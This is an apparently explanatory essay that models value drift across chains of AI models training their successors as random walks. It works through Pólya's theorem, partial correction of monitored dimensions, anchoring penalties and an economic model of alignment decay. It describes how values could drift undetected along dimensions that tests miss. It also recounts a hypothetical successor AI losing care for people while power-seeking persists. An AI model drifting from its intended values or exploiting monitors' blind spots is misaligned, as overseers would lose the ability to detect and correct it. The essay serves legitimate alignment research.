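# Random Walks in High-Dimensional Value Spaces and Drift Along Unmonitored Dimensions

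## The argument and the terms it uses

Value drift is unintended change in a system's values. In AI safety, the term often comes up in discussions of succession, in which AI systems help build the systems that replace them. If each generation passes on its values slightly wrong, the errors may accumulate. According to one argument, they will accumulate without limit even if each error is small and random, because developers correct only the values they measure, and random errors in many dimensions do not tend to cancel out.

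Suppose a laboratory has a model, A, whose values its developers are happy with. A helps to train its successor, B, by writing some of the training examples, grading some of B's answers and drafting part of the document that describes how B should behave. B later does the same for C, and C for D. Before each model goes into service, the developers test it for honesty and for refusal of dangerous requests, and if it scores worse than A did, they retrain it until it matches. They don't test how patient it is with people who disagree with it. If B is slightly less patient than A, the difference doesn't affect any score, so nobody corrects it, and C's training starts from B's level of patience. C may then turn out more or less patient than B. After thirty generations, the model in service is about as honest as A was, to within the accuracy of the tests, but its patience with disagreement may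 be close to A's or very different.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finish unaided at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and an Anthropic official, speaking in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), said that the company's model Claude led 26% of the work of building a new model by August. People still supervise this work: OpenAI describes humans as central to it, and METR, an independent research organisation that spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, found researchers there in control and using AI largely as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

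The far end of this trend would be a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not arrived and is not inevitable. The argument about drift applies well before that point, because it requires only that one model's output shape the values of the next.

### Terms

A *value space* is a space in which each point is a complete set of values and each coordinate measures how much a system cares about one thing. If a model could care only about honesty, refusal of dangerous requests and patience with dissent, its values would be a point in three-dimensional space, and a model with slightly different values would be a nearby point. A realistic space has many more coordinates, and nobody has a full list of them. Measuring distance in such a space also requires a decision about how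 large a loss of patience counts as much as a given loss of honesty, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

A *handoff* is one step in which an AI system trains, specifies or corrects its successor. In the chain above, A to B is one handoff, B to C is another, and so on. Rediff reports that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day pause between training one model and using it to train the next. This pause falls at a handoff, which is the natural place to compare the new model's values with the old one's. The argument does not cover values that shift without a handoff, as can happen when a system that has not been retrained meets circumstances unlike those it was trained in.

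A *random walk* is a path made of successive random steps. If x₀ stands for A's values and eₙ for the error at the nth handoff, the values after that handoff are

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + eₙ

and so xₙ is the starting point plus the sum of every error so far. Each step averages zero unless a bias is stated. That is a claim about many imagined repetitions of the same handoff, in which overshoots and undershoots balance. Within one actual chain they need not. A fair coin has no preference for heads, yet after a hundred flips heads and tails typically differ by eight or so. When the average step is different from zero, the walk has a *bias*, and it makes steady progress in one direction. Probabilists call this non-zero average "drift", which is an unfortunate clash, since value drift can occur with no bias at all.

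A walk is *recurrent* if it is certain to return to its starting region again and again, and *transient* if it eventually leaves that region for good.

A *monitored dimension* is a direction in value space along which somebody measures error and corrects it. If a laboratory scores its models on patience and publishes the score but changes nothing in response, patience is still an *unmonitored dimension*. A direction need not match any named trait. For example, if a test yields only the sum of a model's honesty and tact, the result stays the same when honesty falls and tact rises by an equal amount. The trade-off between the two is therefore an unmonitored direction, even though both traits contribute to the test.

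A *restoring force* is any process that on average moves a displaced value back towards its starting point. The developers' retraining provides one for honesty. A restoring force often relies on an *anchor*, a fixed reference such as an earlier model, a data set or a written specification, to which each generation is pulled back. Developers have an anchor if they compare D with A, but not if they compare D only with C, because C has already moved. Comparisons between neighbours can show small differences every time while the distance from A grows. An anchor can also create a restoring force on a dimension that nobody monitors. For example, retraining each model on A's original data to repair its honesty might also restore its patience, if the same data taught A both.

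The last term, *effective dimension*, is the number of independent directions along which the steps vary. It may be far smaller than the number of traits people can name. If honesty, patience and forty other traits all rose and fell together at each handoff, the steps would lie along a single line, so the effective dimension would be one and a test of honesty would also test the rest.

### The premises

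With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Values have many independent dimensions.
2. Each handoff adds a small error to the values, and the error averages zero.
3. Correction acts only on the monitored dimensions.
4. In three or more dimensions a random walk need not return to its starting region.
5. Values far enough from the starting point are harmful.

The conclusion is that a long enough series of AI systems can be expected to arrive at harmful values while each system still passes every test its developers give it.

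"Many" in the opening premise has to mean a high effective dimension, which is the number of traits that can move separately, not the number that can be named. Relevant evidence comes from statistical studies of how values vary in people and in models, and from experiments in which researchers retrain a model on one narrow thing and then score it on a wide range of others. The argument is weaker if traits move together in such experiments, because a few well-chosen tests would then catch most of the error, and stronger if they move separately.

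The premise about errors combines two claims, that each handoff adds error and that the error has no bias, and either could be false on its own. Handoffs might add negligible error if copying values became exact. Or they might add biased error because the training process favours some values over others. A bias moves the values away faster than a pure random walk of the same step size, although it also gives evaluators a definite direction to look in. The most direct evidence on either claim comes from simulated chains of models and from experiments that train real models on their predecessors' output.

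Formal models can help show whether correction stays confined to the dimensions it targets, because a modeller can fix some coordinates and leave others free. The answer also depends on how far training on one trait affects neighbouring traits, which has to be studied empirically. Outside AI, there are cases in brains, genomes and human cultures where performance stays constant while the parts that produce it keep changing.

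The mathematician George Pólya proved the claim about return for walks on a grid. Whether handoffs meet the theorem's conditions is still an open question. There would have to be many handoffs, the errors at different handoffs would have to be roughly independent, and no restoring force could act on those errors. Only the free dimensions count, so a laboratory that monitored all but two of the independent dimensions would leave at most a two-dimensional walk, to which the premise does not apply.

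The theorem supports the conclusion less than its place in the list suggests. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point, but it makes longer and longer excursions in between, so a value could drift a harmful distance in one dimension as well as in thirty. In high dimensions, the values are no longer certain to pass through their starting region again, but that certainty may offer little reassurance anyway, since the return could take a very long time and the walk would then leave again.

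The remaining step is from distance to harm. The evidence for it is mostly theoretical and comes from models of what happens when an agent pursues a goal that omits or misweights some of what people care about. Movement in value space can be harmless. For example, a language model that develops an unusually strong preference for semicolons has moved, but nobody is worse off. The premise therefore needs a reason to think either that most directions matter or that the important ones are among those nobody monitors.

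### Where the parts come from

No single text seems to set out all five premises together. The clearest early source for the random-walk idea is "On Value Drift", a blog essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson starts from the general idea that what happens in any region of space and time depends on what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what the universe allows. He says that values have historically kept changing, so the distance between present values and those of a random future time grows. He thinks this change looks like a random walk, and he sees no obvious limit to how far it can go.

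Hanson argues that whether this is dire depends on who is judging. Someone whose regard for other values falls fast enough as those values get further from their own should expect the long-term future to be very wrong. Someone whose regard falls slowly, or who discounts the future heavily, may not find value drift very disturbing. People can therefore reasonably disagree about how much harm a given distance between values implies.

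Hanson offers the random walk as a reading of history. He doesn't count the dimensions or test whether the steps average zero, and under some of the mechanisms he lists they clearly would not. Random shifts in which agents hold influence could move values in either direction, as could the complicated changes within individuals and whole cultures (he later took the cultural side much further). But competition biases the steps if some values keep winning important contests and so become more common. He also mentions inertia, meaning that values with ties to entrenched systems change less. Inertia shortens the steps but does not pull values back, so it would slow a walk without stopping it. Hanson's walk describes the mix of values across a civilisation, weighted by power, whereas the AI argument is about a single line of descent.

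Hanson doubts that the problem is special to AI. Human culture is already plastic enough to produce a very wide range of values, and he expects AI systems in the shorter run to take on roles near those of humans, which should keep their values fairly human-like. He sees little danger from their values as long as developers build the systems incrementally and keep testing and adjusting them. The danger would come from drift after people stop overseeing them so closely and so often. He even allows that AI might drift less than people do if designers stored its values in a small, redundant module insulated from changes elsewhere, though competition and shifts in influence would still act on such systems. He concludes that people who worry about value drift are really worried about rapid change and about the lack of a world government that could stop it.

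The argument from unmonitored dimensions goes further than his, because it casts doubt on his reassurance about oversight. Frequent testing protects the values that the tests cover, but if the premise about correction is right, the others can start to drift while oversight is still detailed and frequent.

Other writers considered AIs that build their own successors. One contributor to the online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, imagined a first general AI with a thousand separate desires, one of which happens to be care for people. This AI builds a successor with some of the same desires, altered versions of others and some new ones, and the successor does the same. After many rounds, only what every generation has preserved remains. The writer expected tool-building, power-seeking and the enhancement of intelligence to survive because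 the environment rewards them each time. The writer thought care for people would probably be lost, because each successor would have a slightly different concept of it and nothing outside a sufficiently powerful system could reliably correct the change.

In the terms above, that story has a bias along some dimensions and no restoring force along others, so it supports the worry about succession but not the claim that errors average zero. The same writer saw that a powerful AI might notice the change and stop it. The AI might also notice the change and regard it as correct moral reasoning, much as people now regard the process that turned them against slavery. This is a problem for the definition of drift as change that nobody intended, because a system can come to approve of a change that began by accident.

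Another writer gave a better than 30% chance to a future in which competition continues and values keep changing. The writer was challenging the claim that AI systems, free of the quirks of biology, will design successors that share their values exactly, so that the initial mix of values lasts forever. If that claim is right, the error at each handoff is zero and there is no random walk. The writer argued that it takes effort to make sure a successor shares one's values, and that a system less particular about the match can spread faster and try bolder designs. But faithful copiers have more descendants that resemble them, so competition would favour some intermediate level of fidelity, which would probably vary with circumstances.

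An obvious objection is that designers could keep an explicit goal component constant and improve everything around it, which is close to Hanson's idea of a protected module. The writer replied that current systems are too messy for this, and that freezing a component labelled "utility function" would not guarantee that the system's values stayed the same. If the reasoning about the time needed for checking is also right, the size of the error at each handoff depends only partly on engineering. A laboratory might know how to copy values more exactly but accept a less exact copy because checking would slow it down.

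## What the theorem on random walks proves

In 1921 George Pólya proved a theorem about the simplest kind of random walk. A walker starts at a crossing in an endless grid of streets and moves one block at a time, choosing each direction with equal probability. There are two directions on a line, four in a plane, and 2d in d dimensions. Pólya showed that in one or two dimensions the walker is certain to return to the starting point, but in three or more it may never return. Doyle and Snell (2000), in *Random walks and electric networks*, describe this as a positive probability of escaping to infinity.

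*On some random walk problems* (Lo, 2018) traces the question to Pólya's walks in a park, where he kept meeting the same couple although he chose his paths at random. If the couple also wander at random, the gap between them and Pólya is itself a random walk, and they meet whenever it returns to zero. Likewise, if two laboratories start from one model and then hand off independently, the gap between their models' values is a random walk. If both laboratories make errors of the same size, the steps of this walk are about 1.4 times as long as either laboratory's.

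The theorem is usually stated for return to the starting point, but *Transience of walks in the countable complete digraph with complex edge weights* (2025) notes that Pólya proved it for every point of the grid. In one or two dimensions, then, the walker will eventually visit every point.

### Why three dimensions differ from two

Let uₙ be the chance that the walker is at the origin after n steps. The sum u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … is the expected number of visits to the origin, counting the start. Now let p be the chance of ever returning. Each time the walker gets home the process begins afresh, so the chance of a further return is again p, and the expected number of visits is

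1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

This is infinite if p = 1 and finite otherwise. So the walk is recurrent exactly when the sum of the uₙ is infinite.

In one dimension, a walker who is home after 2m steps has taken m steps left and m steps right. The chance of this is the number of ways to arrange those steps divided by 2²ᵐ, which is close to 1/√(πm) for large m. In two dimensions the chance is exactly the square of the one-dimensional chance, or about 1/(πm), as *A non-backtracking Polya's theorem* (2016) shows by counting paths. Each further dimension multiplies the chance by roughly 1/√n, because one more coordinate has to be zero at the same time, so uₙ shrinks like n^(−d/2). The coordinates of a grid walk are not quite independent, since only one of them changes at each step, but *Extending Pólya's random walker beyond probability I. Complex weights* (2025) proves that for d ≥ 3 the chance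 is never more than a constant multiple of n^(−d/2).

The expected number of visits home is an infinite sum, and whether it is finite depends on how fast the terms shrink. In one dimension they shrink like 1/√n and the sum is infinite. In two dimensions they shrink like 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also grows without bound, but so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14. In three dimensions they shrink like 1/n^(3/2), and the sum 1 + 1/2^(3/2) + 1/3^(3/2) + … stays below 2.62. The expected number of visits is therefore finite, so p is below 1 and the walker comes home only a finite number of times.

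Lo warns that this shortcut fails for some other processes, where an infinite sum doesn't by itself imply recurrence. It works for Pólya's walk because the walk starts afresh at each visit home. Lo also complains that the counting hides why dimension matters, and prefers a later method by the mathematician John Lamperti, which tracks the walker's distance from home.

Suppose the walker is far from its starting point, at distance R, and takes a step of length 1. A step straight outwards or inwards changes the distance by 1, and over many steps these changes balance. But by Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways step always increases the distance, by about 1/(2R). In d dimensions, one direction is inward-and-outward and d − 1 are sideways. So as d rises, the sideways steps push the walker outwards more strongly relative to the back-and-forth motion that could bring it back.

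*Anomalous recurrence properties of many-dimensional zero-drift random walks* (Georgiou, Menshikov and colleagues, 2015) gives the exact condition that separates recurrent from transient walks in a broad family whose steps average zero. Let U be the variance of a step toward or away from the origin, and V its total variance over all directions. The walk is transient if V is greater than 2U and recurrent if V is less than 2U. It is also recurrent when V equals 2U, given a mild extra condition. When steps vary equally in all d dimensions, V is d times U, so the boundary is at d = 2.

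### How likely return is

Pólya showed that the chance of return in three dimensions is below 1, but he didn't compute it. McCrea and Whipple put it at 0.34 in 1940, according to OEIS's *Decimal expansion of probability that a random walk on a 3-D lattice*. *On Pólya's random walk constants* (Gaunt, Nadarajah and Pogány, 2023) gives a closed formula for every dimension from three up. In three dimensions, the expected number of visits to the starting point is 1.516, counting the start, so the chance of return is 1 − 1/1.516, or 0.3405. In four dimensions the chance is 0.1932, and *On Pólya's 4D random walk constant* (Gaunt, 2026) gives a simpler formula for it. MathWorld lists 0.135 for five dimensions and 0.073 for eight.

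These return probabilities are less informative about drift than they look. In three dimensions, a walker has a one-in-six chance of undoing its first step with its second, which accounts for almost half of the 0.34. In five dimensions the chance is one in ten, out of a total of 0.135. Most walkers that return in high dimensions therefore do so on their second step.

A value space has no streets, either. If errors can be of any size, a walk will almost never land on exactly the point it left, even on a line, so the useful question is whether it comes back to a neighbourhood of that point. Chung and Fuchs answered it in 1951. Lo states their theorem for walks whose steps are independent and all follow the same distribution:

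- in one dimension the walk is recurrent if the steps average zero and their average size is finite;
- in two dimensions it is recurrent if the steps average zero and have finite variance;
- in three or more dimensions it is transient as long as the steps do not all lie in a space of fewer dimensions.

*Convex hulls of planar random walks* (2017) gives a weaker condition that is sufficient in one dimension, namely that the walker's position divided by the number of steps tends to zero in probability.

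The last item has no condition on the mean or the variance. It depends on how many directions the steps span, but not on their size in each direction. Suppose the errors at each handoff have size 1 in two directions and 0.001 in a third. The walk is three-dimensional and therefore transient, but it takes about a million handoffs for the third coordinate to move as far as the other two do in one.

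*Random Walks in Varying Dimensions* describes a more extreme case, a walk that moves in a plane except at certain fixed times, when it takes a three-dimensional step. The walk is recurrent if these steps are rare enough, but it is still transient when the nth of them comes at about time exp(exp(n^0.4)). That puts the tenth at around step 200,000 and the hundredth at a step whose number has more than 200 digits. Over any period a person could observe, such a walk looks the same as a planar one.

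### Hitting a ball

A result about Brownian motion fits the argument about values better than Pólya's grid does. Brownian motion is what a random walk looks like when its steps are very small and very numerous. Draw a ball of radius r around the original values and count everything inside it as acceptable. If the values have got out to a distance R from the centre, the chance that they ever enter the ball again is

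(r/R)^(d−2)

for d ≥ 3. Duplantier (2007), in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*, derives this from the theory of electric potentials, but it also follows from thinking about a fair game. Give each point a score of D^(2−d), where D is its distance from the centre. As the path wanders, the score goes up when it moves in and down when it moves out, and for this particular score the two balance exactly, so its average stays where it started, at R^(2−d). If the path reaches the ball, the score there is r^(2−d). If it escapes for good, the score falls to zero. With q for the chance of reaching the ball, q × r^(2−d) must equal R^(2−d), which gives the formula.

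A path at twice the radius of the ball re-enters it with probability 1/2 in three dimensions and 1/256 in ten. The chance is higher nearer the boundary. A path only 10% beyond it returns with probability 0.91 in three dimensions, 0.47 in ten and 0.07 in thirty. These figures assume errors of equal size in every direction, so for real models the effective dimension is a better guide to d than the number of traits.

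Re-entry is certain in one and two dimensions. In two dimensions, though, one in ten paths that start at twice the radius reaches a thousand times the radius before coming back.

The same formula applies if nearly all value systems are tolerable and the harmful ones fill a single ball. A walk in one or two dimensions is then certain to enter the ball eventually, but in ten dimensions a walk that starts at twice the ball's radius from its centre has a 1 in 256 chance of ever doing so. High dimension therefore increases the risk if the acceptable region is a small target and reduces it if the harmful region is. The argument about drift depends on the acceptable region being the small target, which the theorem cannot establish.

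### Distance and time

Whether a random walk is recurrent or transient doesn't affect its root-mean-square distance from the start. Suppose each handoff moves the values by an error of length s in a random direction. The squared distance from the start after n handoffs is the sum of the n squared lengths plus a cross term for each pair of errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, the cross terms also average zero, so the mean squared distance is ns² and the root-mean-square distance is s√n. That is about 5.5 steps after thirty handoffs and 10 steps after a hundred, in any number of dimensions.

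Extra dimensions add distance if each brings an equal error of its own. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) gives the root-mean-square distance of standard Brownian motion as √(dt), where d is the number of dimensions, t is the time elapsed and each coordinate has variance t. Values would therefore drift about 5.5 times as far in thirty dimensions as in one. They would drift farther because the total error at each handoff is larger, not because the walk fails to return. Whether real handoffs behave like this, or spread a roughly fixed amount of error over more traits, is an empirical question.

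The time it takes to reach a harmful distance doesn't depend on dimension either, as long as the length of the steps stays the same. Doyle and Snell consider a man who walks at random along a street with a bar at one end and his home at the other, and show that he must reach one of them. The expected number of steps is the product of his distances from the two ends, or 100 if each is ten blocks away. In any higher dimension, a walk with steps of length 1 takes between 100 and 121 steps on average to get ten units from its start.

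The spread of the distances around their typical value does change with dimension. The following table gives the chance of being unusually close to the start, or unusually far from it, at a single moment late in a walk. It assumes that errors are Gaussian and equally large in all directions and that the total step length is the same throughout.

| Dimensions | Within half the root-mean-square distance | Beyond twice the root-mean-square distance |
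|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.002% |

In one dimension, a chain of models has a fair chance of ending up near where it began by luck. In ten dimensions it has almost no chance, because all ten coordinates would have to be small at once. The right-hand column shows that very long excursions are also rarer in high dimensions, because it is just as unlikely that all ten coordinates will be large at once. More dimensions therefore make harm nearly certain if it begins well short of the typical distance, but less likely if it begins at twice that distance. The figures hold approximately for non-Gaussian errors too, because by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent errors with finite variance is close to Gaussian.

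Pólya's theorem is about walks that never stop, but AI handoffs may number in the dozens. On a line, the chance that a walk has not returned to its starting point by step 2m equals the chance that it is there at step 2m, which is easy to compute. About 14% of walks have not returned after thirty steps, and about 8% have not returned after a hundred. In the plane, more than a third have not returned after a hundred steps.

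Since these chances fall so slowly, the average time to return is infinite in both cases. The average is the sum, over every n, of the chance that the walk has not returned after n steps. On a line that chance shrinks like 1/√n, whose sum is infinite, and in the plane it shrinks even more slowly. Probabilists call such walks null recurrent. Georgiou and colleagues also prove that, for their family of walks, the share of time spent in any bounded region tends to zero, whether the walk is recurrent or transient. A chain of models whose values drifted freely in two dimensions would therefore return to its original values infinitely often but spend almost all of its time elsewhere.

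### When the assumptions fail

*Zero mean.* Any bias makes a walk with independent, identically distributed steps transient in every dimension, as Lo points out. *Recurrence and Polya number of general one-dimensional random walks* (2010) proves that a walker on a line is certain to return only if left and right steps are equally likely, however often the walker stays put. The condition is therefore the same when some handoffs are perfect and others are not.

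Bazant, in *Problem Set 3 Solutions*, finds that a walker who steps right with probability p returns to the start with probability 1 − |2p − 1|. For p = 0.55 that is 90%, far higher than the 34% for an unbiased walk in three dimensions. Yet the biased walker moves away faster. After 100 steps its average position is 10 blocks to the right, about equal to the random scatter around it, and after 10,000 steps it is 1,000 blocks to the right, ten times the scatter. The chance of return is therefore a poor guide to how far values will have moved, and a small bias that no one could detect in a dozen handoffs may outweigh the random scatter over thousands.

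*Finite variance.* Some distributions produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. Mathematicians index a common family of them by a number α, and the variance is infinite whenever α is less than 2. *A note on recurrent random walks* states that a planar walk with steps from this family is recurrent only when α = 2, so two dimensions are enough for escape when α is lower. The typical distance also grows faster than the square root of n. With α = 1.5 it grows like n^(2/3), so after 100 steps the walk is some 20 units from its start, compared with 10 for an ordinary walk. Much of that distance tends to come from a few steps. If handoff errors were distributed like this, one botched succession could outweigh a hundred careful ones, and a record of small errors would give little assurance that the next one would be small.

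Chung and Fuchs assume that the distribution of errors doesn't depend on where the walk is. Georgiou and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the zero mean, and the rule about dimensions no longer holds. Their steps fall on an ellipsoid that turns as the walk moves, so that one axis always points towards the starting point. In ten dimensions such a walk is recurrent if its typical movement towards or away from the starting point is at least three times its typical movement in any one sideways direction. In two dimensions it is transient if the sideways movement is larger. Whether these walks return depends only on the shape of the errors. The size of the errors a model makes in copying values could well depend on the values it already has, so counting dimensions wouldn't be enough to tell whether a chain of models must return.

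Errors at neighbouring handoffs may be positively correlated rather than independent, for instance because the same team uses the same flawed training data twice. If the correlation fades quickly as handoffs get further apart, distance still grows with the square root of the number of handoffs, but the effective steps are larger. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive errors and halves with each further handoff, the distance after many handoffs is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

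Of the assumptions, constant step size helps the argument most and has the least support. If the errors shrink from one handoff to the next so fast that their variances have a finite sum, then in any number of dimensions the walk converges with probability 1 to some point, generally not the starting point. For example, if the errors have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their variances add up to 1.64, so the root-mean-square distance from the starting point never exceeds 1.28 times the first error.

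A slower improvement doesn't stop the walk. If the nth error has size 1/√n, the total variance grows without limit, but so slowly that the root-mean-square distance is only 2.0 after thirty handoffs and 3.8 after a million. A laboratory could treat that as a halt for practical purposes. So the argument holds only if copying stays about as inexact as it is now, or at least doesn't improve quickly. Copying could also get worse, with each generation differing more from its predecessor than the last one did.

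Everything above concerns a walk with no restoring force. A restoring force proportional to distance keeps the values it acts on within a fixed spread, in any number of dimensions.

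## Correcting some dimensions and leaving others free

In the argument about drift, the restoring force comes from developers, who apply it only to the values they measure. A small model shows how much this achieves. Take one monitored dimension, and let x be the amount by which the current model differs from A on it. At the next handoff the developers remove a fraction c of that difference, and the handoff adds a new error e with average zero and variance s²:

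x′ = (1 − c)x + e

On an unmonitored dimension c is zero, which leaves the ordinary random walk, x′ = x + e.

Since each new error is independent of the old difference, their variances add. On the monitored dimension, a variance of v becomes (1 − c)²v + s² at the next handoff, and it stops changing when it reaches

s² / (1 − (1 − c)²)

If the developers remove half the difference each time, that limit is 1.33s², and the variance is within 2% of it by the third handoff. On the unmonitored dimension the variance is ns² after n handoffs and has no limit.

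Suppose that values have 100 independent dimensions, that the developers monitor 90 of them with c = 0.5, and that nothing pulls on the other ten, which we call free. If errors are equally large in every dimension, the average squared distance from A's values, in units of s², divides as follows.

| Handoffs | 90 monitored dimensions | 10 free dimensions | Share in the free dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
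| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 29% |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| 50 | 120 | 500 | 81% |
| 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 89% |

An evaluator who plotted distance from A on the monitored dimensions would see it level off at about 11s after three handoffs. After fifty handoffs, the distance across all dimensions is about 25s. It would have been 71s without correction, so monitoring 90% of the dimensions removes only about two-thirds of the distance.

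Correcting the same dimensions more thoroughly barely helps. If the developers removed all of the inherited difference instead of half, the squared distance after fifty handoffs would fall from 620 to 590. If they kept c at 0.5 but monitored five more dimensions, it would fall to 377. Full correction isn't best when tests are noisy, because the developers then train the noise into the model. If the measurement error is as large as the handoff error, the best c is about 0.62.

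The model above adds each new error after the correction, and this order affects the result. If a laboratory instead tests each new model and retrains it before release, it corrects the new error as well, and with c = 0.5 the monitored dimensions settle at 0.33s² each. The ten free dimensions then overtake the other ninety after only three handoffs.

### Which dimensions count for transience

Whether the walk is transient depends only on the number of free dimensions. The chance that the monitored coordinates are all near their starting points approaches a positive constant. With k free dimensions, the chance that the free coordinates are all near theirs after n steps shrinks like n^(−k/2), as in an ordinary walk in k dimensions, so the chance that all the coordinates are near their starting points at once shrinks at the same rate. The walk is therefore transient if k is three or more and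 recurrent otherwise. A laboratory that corrected all but three of ten thousand dimensions would still have a transient walk.

Recurrence matters very little here, though. With 98 monitored dimensions and two free ones, the values are certain to return, but the chance that all 98 monitored coordinates are within s of their starting points at a given handoff is below 1 in 10²⁰. The number of free dimensions, k, is more useful for measuring how fast distance builds up, since the squared distance grows by ks² at each handoff.

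### How little it takes to stop the walk

Suppose something pulls weakly on the free dimensions, removing 1% of the difference at each handoff. However many free dimensions there are, the variance of each then has a ceiling of about 50s², and the walk becomes recurrent.

A weak pull takes many handoffs to have much effect. With c = 0.01, the variance after thirty handoffs is 23s², compared with 30s² for a free walk, and after a hundred it is 44s², compared with 100s². A small pull c caps the variance at about s²/(2c), which a free walk reaches after 1/(2c) handoffs. In the 100-dimensional example, the values therefore never get much further from A than they would after fifty handoffs with no pull, so the cap is useful only if that distance is safe.

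A weak pull also protects poorly against bias. If the average error on some dimension is b instead of zero, the value on that dimension settles around a point b/c from its start. A bias of 0.1s shifts the value by 0.2s when c = 0.5, which is negligible, but by 10s when c = 0.01.

The pull can weaken with distance and still bring the values back. Suppose it moves them inwards by a/R at each handoff, where R is their distance from the start. With k free dimensions, return is certain if a is at least (k − 2)s²/2, and the values settle into a stable spread if a is greater than ks²/2. Both thresholds come from Lamperti's method of tracking distance. For ten free dimensions they are 4s² and 5s². At a distance of 20s, the lower threshold corresponds to an inward movement of 0.2s per handoff, about 6% of the length of a typical error. But if the pull fades faster than 1/R, the walk is transient again.

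So distance grows without limit only if the pull on some dimensions is zero or fades quickly. Over a few dozen handoffs, the argument still holds with a pull of 1% or 2%, because a pull that weak has little time to act.

### A model in which oversight reaches everything

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model alignment as something that decays unless people maintain it. Their model starts from two shares of all economic tasks. The first, m_A, is the share that AI agents can do for less than a human wage. The other, m_H, is the share that people can check within a given budget. The measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. Alignment, τ, is a single number between 0 and 1, and it changes over time according to

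dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − ητΔm₊

where T is the human time that goes into steering and checking AI systems, η is the sensitivity of alignment to the gap, and Δm₊ is the gap when it is positive and zero otherwise. With T and the gap held constant, alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm₊). If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, that is 0.20 for T = 0.1 and 0.56 for T = 0.5. If oversight stops altogether while the gap stays open, alignment decays exponentially towards zero.

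Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Cheaper computing raises m_A towards 1, but m_H depends on experience that people gain partly by doing the routine work AI takes over. They treat the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given.

In this model, any amount of oversight keeps alignment above zero because T acts on the whole of τ. In the partial-correction model, extra effort on the monitored dimensions has no effect on the free ones. The results differ because the first model has only one dimension, so oversight always acts where the error is. The first model's steps are also biased, since the gap always pushes alignment down.

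Catalini and colleagues come closer to the random-walk argument in a remark about AI systems that train on each other's output. They compare this to photocopying a photocopy and say errors accumulate "orthogonally to human values", but a one-number model cannot represent an orthogonal direction. They also argue that using AI to check AI multiplies η, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. In the partial-correction model, adding a second evaluator with the same blind spots does not change the number of free dimensions.

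The gap, Δm, is a rough measure of how much work goes unchecked. If agents could do half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, Δm would be zero and alignment would not decay, even though nobody could check anything the agents did. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from tasks that agents can do and people can't afford to check, but use the net gap as a proxy for when automation outpaces checking.

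The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether more oversight of the usual kind is enough. Which one to use depends on whether anything pulls on the dimensions that nobody monitors, and at least four things might.

### Inferring what nobody measures

Dimensions may influence each other. Control engineers often have to infer a machine's full state from instruments that measure only part of it. They call a system *observable* if measurements over time are enough to reconstruct the whole state, and *detectable* if any part they can't reconstruct dies away by itself. The partial-correction model is neither observable nor detectable. Patience never affects honesty in the model, so even a thousand generations of honesty scores contain no information about patience. Errors in patience also never die away.

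Suppose instead that a model's patience affects the honesty of its successor:

honesty′ = honesty + a × patience + e

If evaluators measure honesty exactly, the change in honesty from one generation to the next is now a noisy measurement of patience, and the system is observable whenever a is nonzero. With errors of equal size on both traits, the error variance of the patience estimate settles at roughly s²/a when a is small. For a = 0.1 that is about 10s², the variance a free walk reaches after ten handoffs. Developers who retrained each model according to this estimate could hold patience within that range indefinitely without testing it.

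To do so, they would need to know a and have some way of changing patience. Knowing a is the harder requirement for AI systems. An engineer can learn how the parts of an aircraft affect each other and rely on that knowledge for the life of the aircraft. The links between a model's traits may change with each new architecture or training method, and there would be only one handoff from which to learn each new set.

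Errors on two traits may also be correlated without either trait influencing the other. If the correlation is 0.9, the error in honesty accounts for 81% of the variance of the error in patience. The remaining 19% still accumulates without limit, reaching 9.5s² after fifty handoffs. A strong correlation therefore slows the walk a great deal but doesn't stop it unless the correlation is perfect.

Retraining one trait can also shift others. The shift removes the predictable part of another trait's error if it matches the correlation between the errors, but adds to the drift if it is unrelated to them. For example, if correcting each of 90 monitored traits also moves patience by a tenth as much, in a direction unrelated to patience's own error, the variance of patience grows by 1.9s² per handoff instead of s². In that case, monitoring more traits would increase drift along the dimensions left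 free.

### Anchors

An anchor can pull on dimensions that nobody has named. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. They often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of a fixed reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

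p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference. If the grader doesn't care whether an answer is patient or curt, training leaves the balance between patient and curt answers where it was. This is a good reply to the claim that correction reaches only what developers measure.

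Whether the reply works over many generations depends on the choice of reference. If every generation uses A, the nth model's probabilities are A's multiplied by exp(rₙ/β), so only the latest reward's errors count. If each generation uses its predecessor, the multiplier is exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/β), and the errors in all the rewards add up in the exponent, again forming a random walk. Developers would have a reason to choose the predecessor, because a penalty for diverging from A applies to changes in skill as well as character and would hold back a much more capable successor.

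The penalty also applies only to the inputs it is computed on, which during training are the training prompts. A change that shows up only in other situations, such as the fourth hour of a difficult task, goes unpenalized. Those changes are the free dimensions of an anchored model. There may be fewer of them than in a model without an anchor, because the same weights produce behaviour in many situations, but experiments are needed to show how far the penalty's effect on some inputs carries over to others. The same applies to mixing some of A's original training data into each later generation's.

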